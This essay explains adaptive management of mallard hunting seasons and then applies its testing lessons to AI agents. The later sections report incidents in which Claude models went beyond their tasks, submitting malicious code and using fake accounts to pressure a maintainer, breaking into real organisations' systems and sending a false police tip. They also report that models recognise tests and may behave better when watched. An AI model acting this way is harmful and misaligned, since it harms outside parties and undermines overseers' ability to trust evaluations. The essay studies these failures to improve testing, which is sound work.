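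The result depends heavily on the standard error. If the scientists had put it at 0.25 million, the same count would have moved the first model's weight to 0.99. Leaving out a source of error therefore makes the weights move too fast, because it makes the standard error too small.

The weights also show only how well the models predict relative to each other. If the crews had counted 10 million birds, the second model would have ended with a weight above 0.999 even though its prediction was off by 2 million. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002) warn managers about this in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*. They add that the method assumes at least one model describes the population properly and continues to do so.

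### What the mallard counts taught

The programme began with four mallard models, which combined opposing answers to two disputed questions. The first was whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace them. The second was how steeply breeding success falls as the population grows, which is called density dependence. If it falls steeply, a population reduced by hunting rebounds quickly and can bear more hunting. The most cautious model assumed that hunting deaths add to natural deaths and that density dependence is weak. The most permissive model assumed the opposite on both questions.

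The table shows the weights that Johnson and colleagues report for the first years.

| Hunting deaths | Density dependence | 1995 | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to natural deaths | Strong | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Add to natural deaths | Weak | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Replace natural deaths | Strong | 0.25 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |
| Replace natural deaths | Weak | 0.25 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

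A single count nearly eliminated the idea that hunting deaths replace natural ones. This was too fast, because the calculation treated each model's survival and breeding rates as exact, although it allowed for errors in the survey and the harvest rate. The scientists had also estimated the additive survival model directly from data, but had partly fixed the replacement survival model's parameters to fit its theory. A model loses weight for any bad prediction, so the replacement models may have failed because of a poor figure for natural survival and not because they were wrong about hunting.

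Later counts reversed one of the two conclusions. Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that by 2007 the weights still favoured additive hunting deaths but had shifted to favour weak density dependence. The recommended policy became more cautious than in the programme's early years. This would have made little difference to hunters in 2007, because the survey found 9.05 million mallards and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still calculated that a liberal season was best.

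The early weights may have reflected too much confidence, or the best model may change over time. Johnson and colleagues warned in 2002 that hunting deaths might add to natural deaths when ducks are scarce and partly replace them when ducks are crowded. In that case, the weights would keep shifting as the best model changed.

Reweighting can't correct an error that all the models share, and the mallard models all used the same predictions of how many birds hunters would take under each package. In 2000 the programme expected hunters to take 13.0% of adult males in a liberal season. The Service checks such predictions by banding ducks before the season and tracking how many bands hunters report. The measured average for the liberal seasons of 2002 to 2006 was 11.3%, even though officials had lengthened the period in which states could hold their seasons. The Service had predicted that the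 longer period would raise the mallard harvest rate by 15%, but the measured increase was 0.9 percentage points, or roughly 9%, with a wide margin of error. The Service now uses 11% for a liberal season. This part of the programme worked well because banding measures the harvest rate directly and the correction doesn't depend on which population model is right.

### One model instead of four

For the 2025 season, the Service replaced its four mallard models with a single integrated population model, which combines several kinds of monitoring data and estimates both disputed quantities on a continuous scale. The model can therefore represent hunting deaths as partly replacing natural deaths, which is more plausible than either extreme.

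The drawback is that one set of equations now represents all the uncertainty. If their general form is wrong, there is no rival model whose weight can increase. The estimates can also be hard to interpret. In its separate model of western mallards, the Service multiplies the harvest by a factor that allows for replacement, and estimates this factor at 1.29 for Alaska and 0.57 for the southern Pacific region. Taken literally, these estimates mean that shooting 100 birds reduces the population by 129 in Alaska and by 57 in the southern Pacific region. The Service advises caution because the factor doesn't represent any biological mechanism.

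The programme missed its counts in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and kept running on model estimates. Those estimates couldn't be used to test the model that produced them. Biologists in the Mississippi Flyway, the migration corridor along that river, worried that the drought of 2021 made a liberal season unwise for 2022–23. The Harvest Management Working Group notes that officials may revise a season they have already set, but only in "extreme situations", and that nobody has agreed what those are.

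### Learning from the same rule every year

Flores, in *Why no ducks?*, counts 28 consecutive liberal hunting seasons in the Mississippi Flyway. Repeating the same rule still allows some learning, because the numbers of ducks and ponds vary even when the rule does not. Since 1992 the mid-continent population has ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million. This variation helps show how breeding success changes with crowding, but it is much less useful for learning how hunting affects the population.

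We can roughly estimate how much less by applying the earlier survival figures to 6.6 million ducks. Those figures were 62% with a normal harvest of 11%, and 70% without hunting if hunting deaths are additive. If good weather for hunters raises the harvest to 13%, the additive model predicts about 90,000 fewer survivors than the replacement model, well below the 2024 count's standard error of 250,000. If officials close the season, the additive model predicts about 470,000 more survivors than the replacement model, allowing for some continued harvest in Canada. Because the expected evidence grows with the square of the gap between predictions, one closed season would provide about as much evidence as 25 seasons with a 13% harvest.

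Even when hunting rules do change, comparing years with strict seasons to other years is not a fair test, because officials choose strict seasons when ducks or ponds are already scarce. Hospital records have the same problem, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients.

The duck programme practises passive adaptive management, in which managers choose the best rule under their current weights and learn from whatever results follow. In active adaptive management, managers also count the information a rule would produce as a benefit, and may accept a smaller harvest now to get it. Before the programme began, some researchers had called for experiments with hunting rules.

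Johnson and colleagues calculated how much such experiments could be worth. They compared the average harvest if managers knew which of the four models was right with the average harvest under the best fixed strategy if they never found out. With perfect control over the harvest, knowing the right model would add 90,000 mallards a year. Under the real objectives and hunting packages, it would add only about 20,000, or some $4 million a year in economic activity. Three of the models gave the same harvest whether or not managers knew which model was right.

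They also computed the best active strategy, whose harvest rates differed from those of the passive strategy by less than 1 percentage point on average. The differences were largest at populations below 5 million, where the active strategy often allowed more hunting. Managers would find it hard to defend extra hunting at such low numbers as a way to learn.

This is a good argument against costly experiments to choose among those four models, but a weaker one against experiments in general, because it assumes that one of the four is right. Johnson and colleagues were increasingly worried about how ducks would respond to conditions outside past experience, and deliberately changing the rule could help with that. When managers and scientists discussed their regrets in 2023, some groups thought the programme should have emphasised research and experimentation more.

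Pintails, another duck species, offer some of the contrast that mallards lack, because their daily limit rose from one bird to three in 2025. The 2026 count was 2.0 million, down from 2.2 million the year before, but the difference is within the survey's error. Todd Arnold, a scientist at the hunters' organisation Delta Waterfowl, told Outdoor Life's *Mallard Numbers Continue to Decline, According to Latest USFWS Survey* (2026) that he wanted to see the harvest data before judging the new limit. Because the limit changed everywhere at once, during a dry period, even those data may not separate its effect from the weather's.

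### The 2026 mallard decline

*Waterfowl Population Status, 2026* (Dooley, Rhodes and Zimpfer, 2026) estimates that there were 5.9 million mallards in the traditional survey area, 11% below 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. Managers do not use this figure to set seasons in the middle of the country, because the survey area includes Alaska and leaves out the Great Lakes states.

Most duck scientists blame the decline on drought. Mallards breed on prairie ponds, and several dry years have meant fewer young. In *Waterfowl Season Outlook* (Murphey, 2026), an article from the conservation group Ducks Unlimited, panellists said that water on the prairies affects yearly changes in duck numbers far more than hunting does, and rejected claims that current hunting rules caused the decline. They are probably right about the yearly changes, since a harvest rate that stays near 11% can't explain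 why numbers rise in one year and fall in the next. But a steady harvest could still hold the population at a lower average level, and yearly changes provide little evidence about whether it does.

The continental decline may have other explanations. Outdoor Life reports that breeding ducks are shifting north, with numbers down 24% in the eastern Dakotas and up 16% in southern Saskatchewan. A shift within the surveyed area can't lower the total by itself, but it could if the birds breed less successfully where they settle. The Wisconsin Waterfowl Association's *WWA Town Hall Meeting Recap* (2026) mentions a study that found fitness-reducing genes from European game-farm birds in 75% of the state's urban mallards. These genes are a plausible long-term concern, but a finding about urban ducks in one state is weak evidence about a continental decline.

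The next counts will partly test the drought explanation. Ponds increased by 14% in 2026, so mallards should recover if the wet conditions last. Because the season will probably stay liberal in the meantime, a recovery would support the drought explanation but would not show the effect of hunting. Murphey reports that the Service is expected to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. But Drieslein (2026), in *Outdoor Insights*, quotes an assessment that a moderate season is only "a couple of steps away".

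### When the better forecast gives the worse decision

Model weights reward accurate forecasts, on the assumption that a model that predicts better will also lead to better decisions. Boettiger (2021), in *The Forecast Trap*, shows with a simulated fishery that this can be false. Let Y be the stock left after fishing. The true growth by the next year, before random variation, is

0.002 Y⁴ (1 − Y/10)

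The manager doesn't know this and has two simpler models:

Model 1: 2Y (1 − Y/16)

Model 2: 0.5Y (1 − Y/10)

The best long-term policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch the growth. The table follows from the three formulas.

| | Stock with the fastest growth | Growth from a stock of 5 | Growth from a stock of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fishery | 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
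| Model 1 | 8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Model 1's forecasts are far too high, but it correctly identifies the stock size that gives the highest yield. A manager who follows it leaves 8 units in the sea and catches about 1.6 a year. Model 2 forecasts much better, but a manager who follows it fishes the stock down to about 5 units, which yields only 0.6 a year.

Boettiger then simulated adaptive management with a starting weight of 99% on Model 1. A single update moved nearly all the weight to Model 2, and the fishery earned 31% of what it would have earned if the manager had kept to Model 1 without learning. Using 42 versions of the same equation instead of two helped only slightly.

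The trap requires that the true model be missing from the set and that some wrong model have the same best policy. Boettiger argues that both conditions are common, because nobody has a true model of an ecosystem and managers use simple rules that suit many different models.

A careful manager might notice that Model 2 is wrong. By the formulas, it predicts growth of 1.3 from a stock of 5, and the manager would see about half that every year. Boettiger thinks the manager would have little sign of a problem, which seems too pessimistic for the two-model case. But noticing may not help. If the manager refits the same kind of equation with a lower growth rate, the predicted growth still peaks at half the unfished stock, and the manager concludes that the fishery is naturally poor when overfishing has made it so.

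A second reply is to widen the set of models. Boettiger acknowledges that a flexible statistical method that doesn't assume a fixed formula for growth would avoid the trap in this example if it had enough data from enough different stock sizes. Collecting those data could mean deliberately letting the stock recover, which is an argument for active learning. Real ecosystems would need far more data than this example.

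The example also gives managers no reason to prefer models that forecast badly. Boettiger knew the truth and so could pick out Model 1. A real manager would have many poor forecasting models to choose from, and most would have the peak in the wrong place too. The practical lesson is to ask which feature of a model determines the decision and collect evidence about it. Fisheries scientists can also test the whole harvest rule in simulation before they use it, provided that some of the simulated fisheries have differently shaped growth curves.

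The duck programme is exposed to the same problem. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the original mallard models used straight-line relationships, which made the population grow fastest at half the size the habitat can support. Relationships of other shapes would move that peak and change the best harvest, and Runge and Johnson had shown that existing data were not always enough to distinguish between the shapes.

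### Why programmes falter

Many attempts at adaptive management make less progress than the duck programme. In 2007 the ecologist Carl Walters, who helped to develop the idea in the 1970s, reviewed about 100 attempts and judged most of them failures because nobody had carried out the planned experiment. The main reasons he gave were too little funding for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to lead the work. Walters was looking for deliberate experiments, a standard that the duck programme also fails to meet.

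*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) attributes more of the problem to the method. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, managers spent about a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower dam to suit fish, boaters and electricity production. They reduced the river to three states and four flow patterns to make the optimisation manageable, and people still disagree about which flow pattern is best. A proposed plan for horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, whose harvest affects the shorebirds there, covered several species but only two rival models. Making one part of the problem more realistic forced managers to simplify another, so in practice many of them fall back on experience and rules of thumb.

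Chapman and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a partial remedy, because a policy can train on many detailed simulators without anyone first choosing the best model. That would ease the computing problem but wouldn't supply the missing evidence, since about 30 yearly duck decisions are far too few to train or check a policy on real outcomes. Chapman and colleagues also accept that an environment whose dynamics keep changing remains hard for any method.

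Environmental change is already a problem for the duck programme. The programme optimises over an indefinitely long horizon, but managers in the Atlantic Flyway told the 2023 meeting that its projections are probably unrealistic even 30 years out. Climate change doesn't always call for caution. In one simplified analysis presented at the meeting, the best policy for a harvest objective was more liberal in futures where prairie ponds were more sensitive to climate.

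Declining funding is the more immediate threat. The operating budget of the branch that flies the surveys fell by 21% between 2015 and 2023, and by 2023 the Service had about half as many pilots as seven or eight years earlier. In a talk titled "An emerging crisis for AHM" (adaptive harvest management) at the meeting, two of the programme's scientists argued that it had grown too rigid to absorb shocks such as the pandemic.

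Even a fixed strategy needs a count to look up in the table, so the low value that Johnson and colleagues put on finding the right model doesn't justify cutting the surveys. The paperwork is easier to reduce. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), the Service will issue a hunting memorandum every three years but still decide on harvest levels annually. Some groups at the 2023 meeting wanted to consider setting the seasons only every two or three years. That could save effort, but if the counts also became less frequent, a run of bad breeding years could go unnoticed until the next decision.

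## What carries over to testing general AI systems

Several testing practices from medicine, fisheries and pest control suit AI agents, although some need changes. An agent is a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, that can also take actions such as running programs or filling in web forms. The practices carry over partly because an agent, like an insulin pump, works in a closed loop. To book a train ticket, for example, it reads a page, clicks, and then reads the page that results. Its surroundings are also open, because websites change without notice and strangers respond to what it does. However, a developer can collect more answers from a language model in a few minutes than the duck programme has made decisions since 1995.

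### Averages and worst cases

A good trial of an insulin pump reports time below 70 mg/dL as well as time in range, because a healthy average can hide dangerous lows. Standard tests of language models mostly report how often a model gets hard questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how consistently models get easy ones right.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions, one of which asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill with the names, wording or picture changed. When four people tried one question from each group, 91% of their answers were correct. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times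 each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% by the stricter standard. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Single try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16, maths and symbols | 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
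| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have got 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Testers can find such errors by asking many different questions once each. But across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right only some of the time, and testers can find those only by repeating them.

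Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these scores are not everyday error rates. They also don't measure danger, because mistakes like miscounting mugs are harmless. For an agent, the closest equivalent of time below 70 mg/dL is the share of tasks in which it does something harmful or forbidden.

### Tests that reached real people

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a figure of that kind by accident. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately left internet access on, which was the institute's standard practice at the time. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic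 puts on its generally released models.

In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. At a rate of 21%, a tester who ran the task only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of this behaviour.

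In other tests, the testers didn't know that the model was online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online.

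In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact minimal. In one incident, covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia. Its assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

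Drug developers limit harm during testing by starting with a few volunteers, and the feral cat researchers did so by leaving out the poison. AISI now similarly holds that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

Shadow mode can test an agent only until its next step depends on the result of a blocked action. If a developer blocks an agent's ticket purchase, for example, no confirmation page comes back, and the test ends there unless a simulated website supplies one. Testing long tasks safely therefore requires a simulator, which may leave out something important.

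### Stages and stopping rules

Staged release, as in Utah's prescribing pilot, needs the least adapting. The developer of an email agent could first let it only write drafts, then let it send emails that a person has approved, and finally let it send emails without approval to a short list of recipients. By the rule of three, 300 emails without an error would rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for emails like those 300.

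Stopping rules for untested conditions are harder to transfer to AI agents. Tuna scientists can declare exceptional circumstances when a number falls outside the range their simulations covered, but an agent takes in text and pictures, which have no obvious range. Developers can more easily define untested conditions by what the agent is about to do, such as using a tool or visiting a kind of website that the tests didn't include.

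Suppose an agent had to ask a person before submitting a form on any site outside an approved list. That rule would have given somebody a chance to stop the Philadelphia tip, even if nobody had thought of police tip lines. It would also slow the agent down, and a person who receives fifty requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

A stopping rule works only if somebody notices that its condition has been met. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did in tests and found three of the four break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company didn't find the fourth break-in, from January 2026, until August.

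### New versions

Claude Fable's score for 16 correct answers out of 16 rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, which suggests that a test of one version may reveal little about the next. A business that had designed its checks around version 5.1's mistakes would have needed to find out which of them remained and whether version 5.2 made new ones.

Comparing versions of a language model is harder than comparing versions of insulin pump software, where a program can check for different doses. Two language models will word almost every answer differently, so comparing them means judging which differences matter. Kelly and colleagues used another language model to mark the answers. A further model audited the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly correct or defensible. That is accurate enough for questions about counting mugs, but long legal or medical advice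 is much harder to mark.

### Checkpoints and a waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making some of these practices law for the most capable models, known as frontier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of AI development. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.

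These checkpoints come before a model gets wider use, like the phases of a drug trial. To work as those phases do, each would also need an outcome to measure, a number of trials and a criterion for failure, all fixed in advance. For an agent, phase 1 could count forbidden actions in a sealed environment. Phase 2 could test whether the agent is useful to a few hundred supervised people, and phase 3 could randomly assign thousands of people to the new agent or their usual tools. Only phase 3 would show whether people do better with the agent than without it, so a set of test questions can't replace that phase.

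Setting those criteria would be difficult. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects disputed judgement calls about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models, and considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

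The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei worries that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, which would then build theirs, without people understanding or intervening.

Control theory gives some support for a wait. The aggressive controller in the textbook example became unstable because it kept correcting before its earlier corrections had taken effect. A wait gives people time to see what one model does before it helps shape the next. The length needed depends on how quickly problems are discovered. A 90-day wait starting at the January break-in would have ended months before Anthropic discovered the break-in.

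Anthropic is adopting a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland's group estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and 60-to-90-day waits by about two months. Both figures are very uncertain, and the second generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027. Lifland wants a longer wait and would prefer a complete pause in AI research and development, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

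Anthropic has also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough. This is closer to a staged rollout because the next step depends on results, although the company judges those results itself. A waiting period with a fixed end date can pass without anyone learning anything, so it would be more useful to require the company to complete specified tests before the period ends.

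### Models that recognise a test

Cats in the jarrah forest apparently noticed the researchers' cameras and slowed down, and patients know when they are in a trial. But being in a trial does not change how a patient's liver responds to insulin, whereas a language model's whole response can depend on whether the situation looks like a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Considering this need not change what the model does, and Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring whether it did. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive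 choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 96% of test runs as tests. A thousand test runs would produce about 14 cases of misbehaviour, or 1.4%. A million runs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%, just as collecting a million hospital records would not remove confounding.

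Testers can run the same task with and without the clues that reveal it is a test, and report how much the model's behaviour changes. This is a better check than looking only at the 4% of runs in which the model showed no suspicion, because those tasks may be unusual and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that belief had caused the attacks, the model might have been harmless outside tests. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, and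 recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

Unlike an insulin pump, a general AI system may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour much weaker evidence. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in the recreated test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

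### Shared failures and changing users

Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If a misleading web page fools one, it will probably fool most of the others, just as one wet season can ruin every plot on a farm. Their mistakes can also add up, because the agents may all use the same payment service or edit the same files. Insulin pumps share software too, but each acts on a different body, so one patient's overdose doesn't affect the next patient.

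Models from different companies are less useful as checks on one another than they might seem, because they often fail the same questions. In one group of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. Of the 108 answers to that question, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues found the same tendency in most groups that at least two models had trouble with.

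*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual tasks, such as counting tangled loops. All six failed the same 31 or more tasks, even though different models mostly solved different tasks. The best model solved only nine, so the six together solved at most 54. People averaged 96%.

People also adapt to an AI system in ways that earlier tests can't capture. A user who has seen a hundred good answers may stop checking them, and a fraudster who learns how to trick one agent can use the same trick on every copy. A low error rate in the first month of a staged release may therefore not last, even if the software stays the same.

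Developers adapt to tests as well. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions to keep the rest out of training data.

### Can millions of cheap tests replace the wait?

Some developers may object that none of the delays in biological testing need apply to software. Testers can restart a model from exactly the same state as often as they like, which they can't do with a patient or a greenhouse. The three million failure-free runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate would be impractical for a sepsis treatment but may be feasible for a short software task. Doctors can't rerun the events that led to a patient's death, but Järviniemi and colleagues could replay a dangerous scenario in simulation and change one detail at a time.

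This argument is strong for errors that show up in the answer itself. Large test runs can find unreliable arithmetic, rare crashes and mistakes introduced by a new version, and there is no good reason to wait a season to find them. Because test runs are easy to repeat, it is also easier to run the 16-answer test than to argue about whether a single answer was typical.

However, the runs have to cover the conditions of real use. A million runs on one simulated website test an agent only on that website, just as a million plants in one greenhouse compartment test a controller only in that compartment. Proofs are limited in a similar way, because they hold only if their model of the surroundings is right. For example, a proof that an agent could harm nobody because it had no internet access would not have applied to the tests where a configuration mistake gave the agent access.

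Testers also have to recognise failures among millions of records. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The searchers also already knew about the four incidents, which probably made those incidents easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

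Other effects depend on what people do over time, so running the software faster or in more copies won't make them appear sooner. If an agent writes code with a hidden weakness, an attacker may not exploit it for months. A company that hands its bookkeeping to agents may discover only at the next annual audit that its staff can no longer spot errors. A developer can study these effects by giving a new agent to a randomly chosen share of customers first and following both groups long enough for the harm to appear.
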